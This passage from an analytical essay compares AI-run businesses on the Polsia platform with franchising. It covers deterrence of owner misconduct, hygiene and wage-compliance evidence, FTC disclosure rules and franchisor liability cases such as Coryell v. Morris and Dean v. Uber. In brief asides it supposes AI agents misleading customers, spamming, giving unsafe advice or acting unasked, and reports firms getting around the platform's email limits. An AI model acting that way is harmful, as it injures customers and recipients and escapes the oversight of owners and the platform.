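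McDonald's charged an initial fee of only $45,000 at the time, so it appeared to be giving away several hundred thousand dollars with each restaurant. Kaufmann and Lafontaine think its franchisees didn't have the wealth to pay more up front. Klein finds this "incredible", since people who buy a restaurant from a retiring franchisee manage to finance the purchase. He thinks a large fee would undermine the threat of termination, because courts or state laws would probably make the franchisor refund it. A franchisee who had paid V in advance and got it back on termination would lose nothing by cheating and would still gain G. Klein's argument seems strong for a chain as safe to lend to as McDonald's, but some good candidates may still have lacked the money.

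Money that a franchisee has already paid does not deter cheating either, a point on which Klein corrects his earlier work. That money is gone whether or not the franchisee cheats, and only future losses matter. By the same reasoning, having paid Polsia for six months does not make an owner more careful. A deposit that owners got back if they left in good standing would deter cheating, because they could still lose it.

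The franchisor's promise of future profit also has to be believable. At a discount rate of 10%, profit worth $500,000 today equals $50,000 a year for ever. A chain will keep leaving that profit to a franchisee only if running the unit with employees would cost it over $50,000 a year more. This is how Klein interprets the fate of the franchisees of Fotomat, an American chain of photo-processing kiosks. Once Fotomat realised that it could run outlets more cheaply with employees, it flooded the market with its own outlets and raised its franchisees' costs until they went out of business.

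A platform may find it even harder to make such a promise. Its agents can run the firm without the owner, so if the platform pushed the owner out, it would lose only what the owner contributes. Owning what the agents build doesn't protect an owner if the platform raises its fees or its share of revenue. A car dealer whose knowledge the platform can't replace is in a better position than someone who let the software choose the business.

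### How little most owners stand to lose

Suppose a franchisor has a 5% chance of catching and terminating a franchisee who cheats. If the franchisee would lose $500,000 by being terminated, the threat deters any cheating that would bring in less than $25,000. That probably covers most savings from skimping on meat and cleaning.

An owner might instead clear $20 a month from an AI-run firm and have a 50% chance of leaving the platform each month, roughly the rate at which Polsia loses new customers. That owner can expect $20 this month, $10 on average next month, then $5 and so on, for a total of $40. With the same 5% chance of closure, the threat deters only violations worth less than $2 to the owner.

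| Chance that a cheat is caught and terminated | Gains deterred: franchisee with $500,000 at stake | Gains deterred: owner with $40 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Up to $25,000 | Up to $2 |
| 50% | Up to $250,000 | Up to $20 |
| 100% | Up to $500,000 | Up to $40 |

Even a platform that caught every offence could deter only those that gain the owner less than $40, and the figure is lower for many owners. Cera said in May that about 10% of the firms had ever earned a dollar. An owner whose firm Polsia closes could also start again with another email address or move to a rival, and so would lose very little.

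The threat is more useful against the few successful owners. Someone who clears $1,000 a month and has a 5% chance of leaving each month has about $20,000 at stake, so a 5% chance of losing it deters misconduct worth up to $1,000. Cera would also like to build a marketplace where owners can sell their firms, which could help with owners who are about to leave. Klein notes that a franchisee in the final months of a contract has no future profit to protect, and so will behave well only if they can sell the unit. An owner with a firm worth selling would have the same reason to keep it in good order, as long as buyers can find out about past misconduct.

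The threat of losing the business deters cheating only if the owner decides whether to cheat. An owner who never reads the nightly email can't be deterred from something the agents did unasked, and the agents lose nothing when the platform closes the firm. For most firms, then, a platform has to prevent bad conduct directly, with limits that the agents can't bypass.

### Whether franchised units are worse

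If free riding matters, franchised units should do worse than company-owned ones on things that customers can't easily check. Restaurant hygiene is a good test. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, deducting a fixed number of points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. Customers almost never saw the results until January 1998, when the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows, after a television programme had filmed dirty kitchens with a hidden camera.

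Before the grade cards appeared, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent ones, after allowing for location, type of food and other differences. Within chains, franchised units scored about 0.6 points lower than company-owned units. At Burger King, franchised units averaged 4.89 points lower. After the cards appeared, the Burger King gap fell to 0.1, and the average gap across all chains almost disappeared. Cleaning should cost the same in both kinds of Burger King, so costs are unlikely to explain the earlier gap. Franchisees had more probably been relying on the chain's reputation, and stopped when customers could see each restaurant's own grade.

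Restaurants that changed ownership support the free-riding theory less clearly. Before the cards, 34 units went from franchised to company-owned, and their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But the average score of the 20 units that went from company-owned to franchised also rose, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner tends to make improvements at first, but this is hard to confirm with so few restaurants.

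The average franchise gap was also far smaller than the effect of telling customers each restaurant's grade. Only about a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A before the grade cards. The mean score for all restaurants then rose from 76.77 to 89.62, although part of this rise came from an earlier change in the scoring rules.

Some other evidence supports this, but not all of it does. Steven Michael found in 2000 that restaurant and hotel chains that franchised a larger share of their units tended to have lower quality. He compared different chains, though, so the reason may be that weak chains were more willing to franchise. Klein cites a contrary result from Brickley and Dark, who found that units near motorways were more likely to be franchised, even though few customers return there and free riding should be easiest.

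Wages are even harder for customers to see than hygiene. Ji and Weil (2015), in *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance*, studied the top 20 American fast-food brands and found far more violations of federal minimum-wage and overtime rules at franchised outlets than at similar company-owned ones. Elmore (2018), in *Franchise Regulation for the Fissured Economy*, reports from Weil's work that franchised outlets were 24% more likely to break the rules and, where investigators found violations, owed workers about 50% more in unpaid wages. Half of the brands had no violations at any of the company-owned outlets that investigators examined, though their franchisees often owed substantial sums.

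These chains evidently knew how to comply with wage law. Elmore argues that the chains monitor franchisees closely on matters that affect the brand but don't check whether franchisees pay workers properly, and that some personnel policies the chains recommend create legal duties franchisees don't know about. Weil, who later ran federal wage enforcement, blames the franchise structure itself. Bloomberg Law's *Is Franchise Model a Recipe for Fast-Food Wage Violations?* (2016) describes that theory as open to debate. Investigators don't pick restaurants at random, so some of the difference may come from where they chose to look.

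Still, the wage findings are more worrying for AI-run firms than the hygiene findings. A chain loses customers over a dirty kitchen, but few customers leave because a cook wasn't paid overtime. People who receive unwanted email from an AI-run firm are in much the same position as the cook, since they don't pay the platform and so can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

### Company-owned units as a benchmark

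Most chains franchise some units and own others. Lafontaine and Raynaud report that American franchisors own about 20% of their units on average, although about a quarter of franchisors own none. In France, about 78% of franchised chains have both kinds.

Jeffrey Bradach studied five American restaurant chains in the 1990s and found that company-owned and franchised restaurants helped keep each other up to standard. A franchisor that runs its own restaurants knows what it costs to clean a kitchen or serve lunch in a given time. If a franchisee says that a standard is unaffordable, the franchisor can point to company restaurants that meet it at a profit. Likewise, a company manager whose results fall behind those of a nearby franchisee has to explain why.

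Chains also use company-owned units to test new products and equipment, because they can order their own managers to try something unproven, whereas franchisees may refuse to pay for it. The chain bears the loss itself if the test fails, and has sales figures to show franchisees if it succeeds.

If Polsia comes to own firms through Cera's fund, those firms could be the first to try a new version of the agents, risking Polsia's own money before its customers'. They would be a less informative benchmark than a company-owned restaurant. A franchisee and a salaried manager run their kitchens differently, so comparing them shows who is doing badly. Polsia's agents would run both groups of firms, so if they misled the firms' customers in one group, they would probably do so in the other, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem. The comparison could mainly show how owners help or hurt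 their firms.

### What takes the place of the brand

An AI-run firm with its own name can't free ride on a famous brand, but it also has no chain's name to protect. Independent restaurants in Los Angeles were in the same position, and they had worse hygiene than the franchised ones.

Polsia's firms do share other things that the platform can't do without. In May their sales email still went out from polsia.app. Email providers judge messages partly by the sending domain, so one firm's spam can send another firm's invoices to the junk folder. Payments depend on Stripe, advertising on Meta, and much of the agents' work on outside AI models. Polsia's bill from Anthropic alone was $1.5 million in the month before the interview. If one of these companies cut Polsia off, thousands of firms would lose the service at once.

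Polsia has behaved much like a franchisor where a shared asset is in danger. It limited each person to one sales email a day from all Polsia firms combined, and anyone who unsubscribed from one firm's marketing was unsubscribed from every firm's. No single owner would have a reason to adopt such rules, since most of the benefit goes to other firms. Cera said that complaints had stayed low and that the domain still had a good reputation. But somebody apparently got Polsia's Twitter account to promote a cryptocurrency, and Cera admitted that he had no rule against it.

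The platform has far more to lose than any owner. Suppose Polsia's future profit is worth $10 million, and a fraud by one firm adds one chance in 10,000 that Stripe closes Polsia's account and ends the business. The expected loss is $1,000, so Polsia should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent the fraud. The owner in the earlier example, with $40 at stake, would hold back only if the fraud brought in less than $2. These numbers are invented, but the platform would still have more to lose if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. Pressure on the platform is therefore likely to achieve more than pressure on its customers.

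This pressure depends on what the companies applying it check for. A payment company looks for fraud and disputed charges, and an email provider looks for spam. Neither is likely to notice an AI-run firm that gives bad advice to customers who never find out, or one whose software leaks personal data without interrupting payments. Like the chains that overlooked unpaid wages, a platform that protects its accounts may do little about harms that don't threaten those accounts.

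A platform can also reduce its own exposure. Cera's plan to move sales email to the owners' own domains would protect honest firms from the others' spam, but Polsia would then have less to lose from a firm that sends too much. He said he would probably keep the same limits on the new domains because he doesn't want Polsia to be responsible for spam. He may be sincere, but Polsia would have a weaker commercial reason to keep them. He is also arranging to run other AI models on rented processors, which would cut costs and make Polsia less dependent on any one supplier's rules.

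Firms with separate names can also share a reputation through a common mark of quality. Lafontaine and Raynaud describe the French *label rouge*, which groups of independent food producers use without being franchisees. There are more than 80 such labels for poultry alone. Each group writes its own rules, inspects its members and can expel those who break them. An expelled producer loses the higher price that shoppers pay for a chicken with the label. A similar mark for AI-run firms would give an owner more to lose than a $20 monthly profit, but only if customers recognised it and paid extra for it.

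## What buyers of a ready-made business must be told

The first person to lose money on an AI-run firm may be its owner, who can spend months paying for a business that never makes a sale. American franchise regulation began with buyers in this position. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found widespread deception in the sale of franchises and of "business opportunities", a looser category that includes vending-machine routes and schemes for stuffing envelopes at home. The FTC required sellers of both to disclose a long list of facts before taking any money.

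The FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule*, a January 2025 proposal, recounts how the agency split its disclosure regulation into one rule for franchises and another for business opportunities. Buyers of a business opportunity often get no trademark and may have little contact with the seller after the sale. Franchisors must still give buyers a long disclosure document, but sellers of business opportunities now provide a much shorter one. A platform that sells AI-run firms could fall under either rule or neither.

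### What a franchisor has to disclose

The FTC's *Definitions* (2020) apply the Franchise Rule to any continuing commercial arrangement, "whatever it may be called", that has three elements. First, the buyer gets the right to run a business, or sell goods, associated with the seller's name, logo or other trademark. Second, the seller exercises significant control or provides significant assistance. Third, the buyer must pay a fee to obtain the business or start running it. The rule applies even if the seller only promises such an arrangement orally.

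The franchisor must give the buyer a disclosure document at least 14 days before the buyer signs a binding agreement or pays. The FTC (2024) lists 23 items that the document must cover, including lawsuits, bankruptcies, fees, the estimated cost of opening, and whether the buyer must personally take part in running the business. The franchisor must also state in bold type on the cover that no government agency has verified the contents.

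The record of outlets may be the most useful item for a sceptical buyer. For each of the last three years, the franchisor must show how many outlets opened, how many it terminated and how many closed for other reasons. It must also supply contact details for current franchisees and for everyone who left during the last financial year, so a buyer can ring both groups. If franchisees have signed confidentiality clauses, the franchisor must warn buyers that some franchisees may be unable to speak freely.

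A franchisor doesn't have to give buyers any earnings figures. If it does, it needs a reasonable basis and written evidence for them, and it must disclose the number and percentage of outlets that did at least as well. For example, if a chain advertises annual sales of $1 million and 30 of its 200 restaurants reach that figure, it must disclose that 30 restaurants, or 15%, did so.

FTC staff (2026) estimate that the rule covers about 4,000 sellers. A deal is exempt if the buyer has to pay less than $735 in total up to six months after the business starts, a threshold the FTC has used since July 2024.

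### The shorter rule for business opportunities

The FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule* (2023) applies when a seller invites someone to start a new business, requires a payment and offers certain kinds of help. For AI-run firms, the relevant kind is providing "outlets, accounts, or customers", including online ones. An established shop that uses AI agents in its existing trade would fall outside the rule because it isn't starting a new business.

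The seller must give the buyer a disclosure document at least seven days before the buyer signs a contract or pays, whichever comes first. The document must disclose any lawsuits for fraud or deception in the past ten years, the refund policy, and whether the seller makes earnings claims. It must also give contact details for earlier buyers. A seller with more than ten buyers in the past three years may list just the ten who live nearest the new buyer.

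A seller who makes an earnings claim must have written evidence for it and disclose the number and percentage of earlier buyers who earned at least that much. In an advertisement, these figures must appear right beside the claim. "Earn enough to buy a Porsche" counts as an earnings claim because a buyer can infer a minimum income from it. NanoCorp's promise of an agent that maximises revenue probably doesn't count, because it includes no amount.

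### How the rules would apply to Polsia

No court or regulator appears to have applied either rule to this kind of platform, so the answers in the table are analysis, and a court might disagree with them.

| Requirement | What Polsia supplies or charges | Does Polsia meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise Rule: a business associated with the seller's trademark | A polsia.app web address, unless the owner buys another | Doubtful |
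| Franchise Rule: significant control or assistance | AI agents that do most of the work | Yes |
| Franchise Rule: payments of at least $735 in the first six months | About $300 in subscription fees | Probably not |
| Both rules: a payment that the buyer has to make | About $50 a month after a free trial | Yes, at present |
| Business Opportunity Rule: an invitation to start a new business | A company that the software names and sets up | Yes |
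| Business Opportunity Rule: an offer of outlets, accounts or customers | A website, and agents that look for customers | Arguable |

Cera's comparison with Shopify answered the charge that he controls the firms. It helps him less under the Franchise Rule, where significant assistance can take the place of control, because he sells assistance. The anonymous critique *$30M for AISLOP* adds that Polsia's published code includes a way for the platform to impersonate an owner and halt any firm. Companies that host other people's software often have such powers, so the agents' daily work is the stronger evidence.

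It is harder to say whether the brand requirement is met. The rule doesn't require the name to be famous, so a polsia.app address might be enough. But in Emerson's view a trademark is useful because of its reputation, and a plumber who sees "polsia.app" at the end of a web address has probably never heard of Polsia. It is also unclear whether an owner who is given such an address has obtained a "right" to trade under the name. Owners can now buy their own domain with one click, and for those who do, the argument that they have bought a franchise is weak. Two owners on the same plan could therefore have different legal positions.

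Most owners pay too little for this question to matter, at least under federal law. Six months at $50 a month comes to $300, well below the $735 threshold. An owner who also spent $10 a day on advertising would pass $735 after about two months if that spending counted. But the rule counts only payments that the buyer has to make, by contract or by "practical necessity", and Polsia lets owners skip advertising. An owner would have to argue that a firm with no reputation can't find customers without advertising.

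A franchise that is exempt from the Franchise Rule because of its low price can still fall under the Business Opportunity Rule, but only if the required payments are below $500. The FTC has raised the Franchise Rule's threshold several times without changing this figure, so a franchise that costs $600 falls under neither rule if they are read literally. Polsia's $300 is below both thresholds, so the Business Opportunity Rule could apply to it whether or not it is a franchise. States may also have stricter laws, such as a requirement to register the disclosure document.

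Whether the Business Opportunity Rule applies depends mainly on whether Polsia offers buyers outlets or customers. A website where a firm can sell its product looks like an online outlet. Polsia's agents also email prospective customers, and the rule covers help in finding customers. But the rule excludes advertising and general business advice, and Polsia could call its sales emails advertising. The critic tested five of the newest sites and found no way to pay on any of them. A site that can't take payments is hardly an outlet, but the rule depends on what the seller offers, and Polsia offers to build a working business.

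If the rule does apply, Polsia would have to change how it signs people up. Cera already keeps the sign-up short to avoid losing customers, and a seven-day wait would probably lose him many more. The free trial might not solve the problem, because the seven days must pass before the buyer signs any contract, and accepting a trial's terms online may count as signing one. Cera also wants to offer a free version. If an owner can start a firm without paying, there may be no required payment, and then neither rule would apply.

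### Automated stores and the promise of income

A platform that neither rule covers still may not deceive its customers, because the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in general, but the remedy is different. As Faye and Zhang (2026) explain in *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital*, the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the provision the FTC had mostly used to recover money only allows it to stop the conduct. To get refunds, the agency now usually needs a violation of a specific rule or statute, or a state's help. An owner of an AI-run firm who paid because of a false promise therefore has a better chance of a refund if the Business Opportunity Rule covers the sale.

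Click Profit's business was similar to that of these platforms. In March 2025, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the company sold people online shops, told them that sophisticated automation and AI would manage the shops, and promised substantial income. The agency said buyers lost at least $14 million. A court issued a temporary restraining order, and the defendants later settled, accepting more than $20 million in judgments and a permanent ban from the industry. Faye and Zhang stress that the claims about AI supported the claims about earnings. The FTC didn't need a new legal theory for AI, since a false statement about what software can do is deceptive if it persuades people to buy.

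Disclosure is meant to protect buyers before they lose their money, because a later court judgment may not recover all of it. In a 2022 case against DK Automation, which included a violation of the Business Opportunity Rule, the FTC obtained a judgment of more than $52 million but suspended part of it because the defendants couldn't pay. In 2023 it sued a company called Automators, alleging more than $22 million in losses.

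The January 2025 proposal would extend parts of the Business Opportunity Rule to business coaching, investment programmes and other "money-making opportunities". Sellers would have to keep evidence for their earnings claims and avoid material misrepresentations. The extension might cover a platform like Polsia even if the platform provides no outlets or customers. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, dissented, mostly over the timing. The proposal was still pending in mid-2026, and in mid-November the FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule* still had its 2011 text.

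### What Polsia's owners have earned

In May, Mixergy's host asked Cera for a firm making $5,000 or $10,000 to show viewers. Cera said the most he had seen was three or four thousand dollars, and that about 10% of firms had made at least a dollar. He didn't say what period the larger figure covered. Both figures refer to revenue. He couldn't say whether the earning firms were profitable, because that would depend on their computing costs and any other marketing spending by their owners.

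According to the critic's figures from the same month, payments connected with customers' firms came to $0.36 million a year, or $30,000 a month. If that is everything the firms took in through Polsia, the 7,437 active ones averaged about $4 each a month. If it is only Polsia's 20% share, they averaged about $20. Some owners may have been paid outside the platform, but in either case the average firm didn't cover its subscription, and by Cera's own figure the typical firm had earned nothing.

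Cera didn't accept that this was low. He said that of the four businesses he built himself in 2025, three made nothing or perhaps $10, and the fourth made a few hundred dollars a month with paid advertising. He had also heard that fewer than 10% of Shopify's merchants make money, but he offered no evidence for that number. It may also refer to merchants who make a profit, whereas his own 10% includes a firm that once sold something for a dollar. In his favour, Polsia was only about five months old, and most new businesses need longer than that.

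Cera also replied that he sells a tool, and that he wasn't trying to sell the idea that people would "magically make millions of dollars". This is an important difference from Click Profit, because nobody expects sellers of tools to disclose how many of their customers succeed. But the critic quotes Polsia's website as offering a system that "plans, codes, and markets your company 24/7". Someone who reads that and lets the software pick the idea has bought something closer to a ready-made business. Cera was more candid than many sellers when he said in an interview that the product "doesn't work well enough for my taste", but most customers sign up without having heard the interview.

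If the Business Opportunity Rule applied to Polsia and Polsia advertised the best firm's revenue, it would also have to disclose what percentage of buyers had done as well. The host counted 8,791 firms on the platform that day. If each had a different owner and only one had reached $3,000, the disclosed percentage would be 0.01%.

### What disclosure can do for owners, and for others

Because Polsia can see the firms' payments, it could produce such figures more easily than a restaurant chain could. For instance, it could calculate the median firm's earnings in its first three months, which would be zero based on Cera's figures.

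Few people will read 23 items before spending $50, however. The FTC's 2025 proposal cites a study in which investors chose different funds depending on whether the one-month or the twelve-month return was more prominent, although both were available. A single line above the payment button, stating that about 90% of firms have never earned a dollar, would probably inform more customers than a long document would. It could also state what happens to a firm when its owner stops paying. The critic quotes a user who complained that customer data disappeared when a subscription lapsed. That is only one complaint, but an owner with paying customers would want to know whether their data could be lost.

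Some people would read the disclosure and sign up anyway, because they enjoy trying or think they will do better than average. Each loses little, but 10,000 customers at $50 each pay Polsia $500,000 a month. If they knew the odds when they signed up, regulators have little reason to object.

It has more reason to care about the people these firms deal with, who receive no disclosure document. Accurate earnings figures could even make things worse for them. If the firms that got around Polsia's email limit had also earned the most, a new owner who read an accurate account of how they did it would learn that spam is profitable.

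## When courts hold a franchisor responsible for harm at a unit

A customer who falls ill after eating at a franchised restaurant may want to sue the franchisor, because the franchisee might be unable to pay damages. *2025 Judicial Update* (Perkins, Mondragon et al., 2025), a paper for franchise lawyers, describes the grounds on which American courts have made franchisors pay for harm at units they don't run.

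A franchisor is vicariously liable if the franchisee was its actual or apparent agent. Actual agency depends on the franchisor's control of the franchisee, and apparent agency depends on what the franchisor led the victim to believe. In either case, the franchisor can owe damages even if it was careful. The victim can also sue the franchisor for its own negligence, but must then prove that the franchisor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm.

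Courts have reached different results on similar contracts. In 1993 a Florida court described the Domino's manual as a "veritable bible" for overseeing a store and left the question of control to a jury. In 2007 a New York court called a franchisor's rules on food preparation, opening hours, menus and uniforms "the typical franchise agreement" and held that the franchisor wasn't liable.

### Control of daily operations

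In July 2016 Steven Morris, delivering pizzas for a Domino's franchisee, Robizza, turned left into Clarence Coryell's motorcycle. Ten operations failed to repair Coryell's leg. A Philadelphia jury found that Domino's had enough control over Robizza to be vicariously liable, and the damages came to $2.3 million. A small appeals panel ruled for Domino's, but nine judges reheard the case and upheld the verdict in January 2025, with one dissent.

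The question in *Coryell v. Morris* was whether Domino's had day-to-day control over how Robizza did its work. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor, whereas an employer can direct the method too. Bowes (2025), writing for the majority, pointed to Domino's fifty pages of operating standards. These covered the length of employees' fingernails, the number of telephones in the store and the amount of cash a driver could carry, and they barred drivers from carrying mace. Domino's could change the standards without Robizza's approval, inspect the store without warning, and end the franchise over violations. In Bowes's view, this left Robizza with "practically no discretion" in running the store.

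Bowes also counted two payment terms as evidence of control. Domino's took a percentage of Robizza's weekly receipts instead of a flat fee, and it could require access to Robizza's bank account to collect the money. The percentage seems weak evidence, because most franchisors charge one and let the franchisee keep the rest so that the franchisor can supervise less.

King (2025), dissenting in *Coryell v. Morris*, replied that Robizza hired, trained, supervised and paid the drivers. Domino's set minimum standards for their age, experience and driving record, and told them to wear seatbelts and stay off their phones, but these requirements added little to traffic law. According to Domino's, its representative visited the store three to five times a year, for about an hour each time.

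King is persuasive about the driving, since the standards didn't cover how Morris should make a left turn. But the majority was reviewing a jury's verdict, and could overturn it only if no reasonable person could have sided with Coryell. Another jury could therefore clear Domino's on the same evidence.

Domino's has asked the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania to take the case, so the ruling may not be final. The International Franchise Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the request in their *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*. The industry has reason to worry about the ruling because, as the law firm Duane Morris noted in *Pennsylvania Court Finds Franchisor Vicariously Liable for Acts of Franchisee Employees* (2025), many franchise systems have similar provisions.

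A Kentucky court had reached the opposite result in 2024, in *Duram v. Domino's Pizza*, which also concerned a franchisee's delivery driver. Domino's alone had drawn the boundaries of the delivery area, and it had set minimum requirements for hiring and training drivers. The trial judge ruled for the victim without a full trial. Perkins and colleagues report that the appeal court reversed that decision because it accepted that these rules protected the brand and gave Domino's no control over daily deliveries.

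An AI-run firm whose owner stays away has less independence than either of these franchisees. Domino's wrote rules for drivers employed by someone else, whereas Polsia's own agents choose the night's task, write the sales email and send it. If fifty pages of rules can amount to day-to-day control, doing the work surely can too. It is less clear whether Naïve, which supplies AI employees to existing businesses, has that control over a customer. A shop that uses an AI employee for its bookkeeping, and checks the books, still runs most of its own operations.

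### Control of what caused the harm

Some courts hold a franchisor responsible only if it controlled the part of the business that led to the harm. In *Exxon v. Tidwell*, a 1993 case about security at a franchised station, the Supreme Court of Texas decided that a general right to control operations was not enough. The victim had to show that Exxon controlled the station's security. Courts in New Hampshire and elsewhere have adopted similar tests.

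The choice of test can decide the case. In *Viado v. Domino's Pizza* (2009), which involved another accident with a Domino's driver, an Oregon court held that a reasonable jury could find that Domino's had enough control over the franchisee to make the franchisee its agent. But Oregon also required control over the specific cause of the harm, so Domino's was not liable. Bowes cited the court's reasoning on agency but set aside the additional requirement because Pennsylvania does not have it.

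California took a related approach to misconduct between a franchisee's employees. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), an employee sued over a supervisor's behaviour. A Domino's area leader had "suggested" that the franchisee dismiss the supervisor, but hadn't threatened to end the franchise if he refused. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2014), a lower court thought this suggestion, together with Domino's detailed standards, could show that the franchisee lacked managerial independence.

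The California Supreme Court disagreed. Under its test, quoted in *In-House Counsel Intensive* (O'Callaghan, Chernow and colleagues, 2024), a franchisor is liable only if it has kept or taken on a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the workplace behaviour of the franchisee's employees. The contract gave the franchisee sole responsibility for recruiting, hiring and training, and Domino's had stayed out of them, so its control over the pizza did not make it liable.

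These narrower tests protect a restaurant chain because it can control the menu and leave the driving and hiring to others. They would protect a platform much less. If an AI agent writes a false advertisement or code that exposes customers' addresses, the platform's software controlled the wording that misled the customer or wrote the code that exposed the addresses. A court applying *Patterson* would also find that the platform chooses, instructs and can replace all of the firm's AI "employees".

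The platform would still have a defence when the owner does part of the work. Suppose an owner mixes a food supplement at home, an AI agent advertises it, and a contaminated batch makes a customer ill. Under *Tidwell*, the platform's control of the advertising wouldn't matter because the contamination happened in the owner's kitchen. But if the customer instead fell ill because the agent had advised taking twice the safe dose, the platform would have controlled the cause.

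### Powers that nobody uses, and shared systems

A franchisor that left the franchisee alone can still be held responsible. Bowes explains that in Pennsylvania a contractual right to control daily work counts even if no one exercises it. A federal court in New Mexico took the same view in *Estate of Anderson v. Denny's* (2013). The franchise agreement allowed Denny's to intervene deeply in how a restaurant operated, and the court decided that this power, though unused, was enough to send the question to a jury.

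Perkins and colleagues therefore advise franchisors to make any right to take over a unit temporary and limit it to particular events, such as a health emergency. A platform would find this advice hard to follow because it could still stop any firm on its servers at any time, even if it gave up the right to do so by contract.

Shared computer systems can also be evidence of control. Trafficking victims have sued several hotel franchisors under a federal law that allows suits against businesses that knowingly benefited from the crime. In *Doe (L.M.) v. 42 Hotel Raleigh* (2024), the victim alleged that the franchisor controlled every detail of reservations, check-in and payment through a central system, limited the staff's ability to refuse or cancel a booking, and set the policy for reporting suspected crimes at the hotel. In an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, a federal court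 in North Carolina decided that these allegations, if proven, could make the hotel the franchisor's legal agent.

In another North Carolina case that year, *Brittian v. Extended Stay America*, a hotel had locked a guest out of her room. Her name was on a "Do Not Rent" list that the franchisors kept in their central reservation system for hotels nationwide. The court let her breach-of-contract claim against the franchisors proceed.

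Similarly, all of Polsia's firms share an unsubscribe list. The list protects the public, but a lawyer could use it to show that Polsia decides whom its firms may contact. A platform that feared this argument might prefer not to have such a list. But the rest of Polsia's shared system would be stronger evidence of control, because Polsia's software does most of each firm's work, whereas a hotel booking system fills rooms that other people clean and guard.

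### Trust in the franchisor's name

Coryell couldn't have used apparent agency, because he was riding past and hadn't relied on the Domino's name. This theory generally requires a victim to show that the franchisor presented the franchisee as acting for it, that the victim reasonably believed this, and that the victim relied on the belief and was harmed.

Courts disagree about how much weight to give a shared logo when deciding whether a franchisor is responsible. In 2005, two federal courts ruled on cases about franchised Waffle House restaurants. One decided that using the logo and signs was the franchisee's act, and so wasn't a statement by Waffle House that the restaurant was acting for it. The other left the matter to a jury, partly because Waffle House's website didn't distinguish franchised restaurants from company-owned ones. In *Pereda v. Atos Jiu Jitsu* (2022), a California court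 required some act by the larger organisation itself. A student had been hurt at a studio that displayed a jiu-jitsu league's banner and appeared on the league's website. The court found the league not liable because it had never advertised its relationship with the studios or suggested that it controlled the training.

Uber has done far more to promote its own name to customers. Jaylynn Dean sued the company in 2023, alleging that her driver had raped her during a ride that November. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent" and awarded her $8.5 million. Her lawyers had asked for $144 million, according to the television station KRDO. The jury rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and that its app was defectively designed, and it awarded no punitive damages.

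Best Law Firms reported in *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* that one juror explained that Dean could easily think the driver worked for Uber, because Uber's own social media posts told customers "you're taking an Uber with your Uber driver". Dean's lawyer Ellyn Hurd made the same point in an Associated Press interview quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that Uber spends billions of dollars to make riders feel that they are riding with Uber. The drivers' status as contractors didn't settle whether Uber was responsible, because apparent agency depends on what the company led the passenger to believe.

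Dean had also argued that Uber should have required cameras in cars and stricter background checks. The jury rejected the negligence claim, so it made Uber pay without finding that Uber had been careless. Uber said this part of the verdict proved it had acted responsibly. It said it would appeal over the judge's jury instructions on apparent agency, Courthouse News reported. In March it asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that Arizona law doesn't allow this kind of liability, according to Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al*.

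The verdict may therefore be overturned, and one jury's decision doesn't bind other courts. But Dean's case was the first of several federal test cases drawn from thousands of similar claims, and Uber lost the second as well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered judgment in that case, *WHB 823 v. Uber Techs., Inc* (2026), in April. Uber settled the third with a Texas woman just before opening statements, as Law360 reported in *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

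Apparent agency would rarely help someone harmed by an AI-run firm. Passengers get into a car because it is an Uber, but hardly anyone buys from a Polsia firm because it is on Polsia. A web address ending in polsia.app is also a weaker statement than the banner in the jiu-jitsu studio. Someone who receives unwanted email hasn't relied on any name.

But if Polsia's own Twitter account promotes a firm's cryptocurrency and a reader buys some because the platform seemed to recommend it, the reader can cite a statement that Polsia itself appeared to make. A platform that marketed its firms as "verified" or offered customers a guarantee would face the same argument. Moving the firms to separate names and domains would weaken any claim of apparent agency, but would not affect a claim of actual agency, because the platform's agents would still do the same work.

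### The franchisor's own carelessness

A franchisor doesn't automatically owe a duty of care to its franchisees' customers. After an arson attack at a Choice Hotels franchise, a victim argued that Choice should have made the hotel install sprinklers, since it had required other renovations. The building met the fire code without sprinklers. The court held that Choice had required the renovations to keep its hotels uniform, and that this didn't make it responsible for fire safety.

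Franchisors have also avoided liability by leaving a dangerous task out of the manual. In *Neely v. Great Escapes Pelahatchie* (2024), visitors to a franchised water park in Mississippi caught E. coli from a pool. The franchisor's manual ran to more than 800 pages but gave no details on chlorination. The franchisor had heard complaints about the water and could have made sure the park dealt with them. A federal court still found that the franchisor had no control over the pool's daily upkeep and so was not liable.

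For a time, a Texas decision about a massage chain seemed to show the opposite risk. Danette Hagman sued after a therapist named Mario Rubio sexually assaulted her at a Massage Heights franchise in September 2017. Two months earlier, another client had told the franchisee that Rubio had assaulted her, but he kept his job. The jury awarded Hagman $1.5 million, apart from punitive damages, and assigned 15% of the responsibility to the franchisor. A state appeal court agreed in 2023 that Massage Heights owed customers a duty of care. The franchisor's manual specified how to train therapists, how therapists should treat clients before, during and after a session, and how to drape them.

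That is no longer the law in Texas. In May 2025 the Supreme Court of Texas, in *Massage Heights Franchising, LLC v. Danette Hagman*, reversed the decision and ordered that Hagman receive nothing from the franchisor. Applying *Tidwell*, the court identified the decision to hire Rubio, which the contract left to the franchisee, as the cause of the assault apart from his own intent. Massage Heights required a state licence, interviews and a background check, but the court treated these requirements as safety guidelines and found no evidence that they had made an assault more likely.

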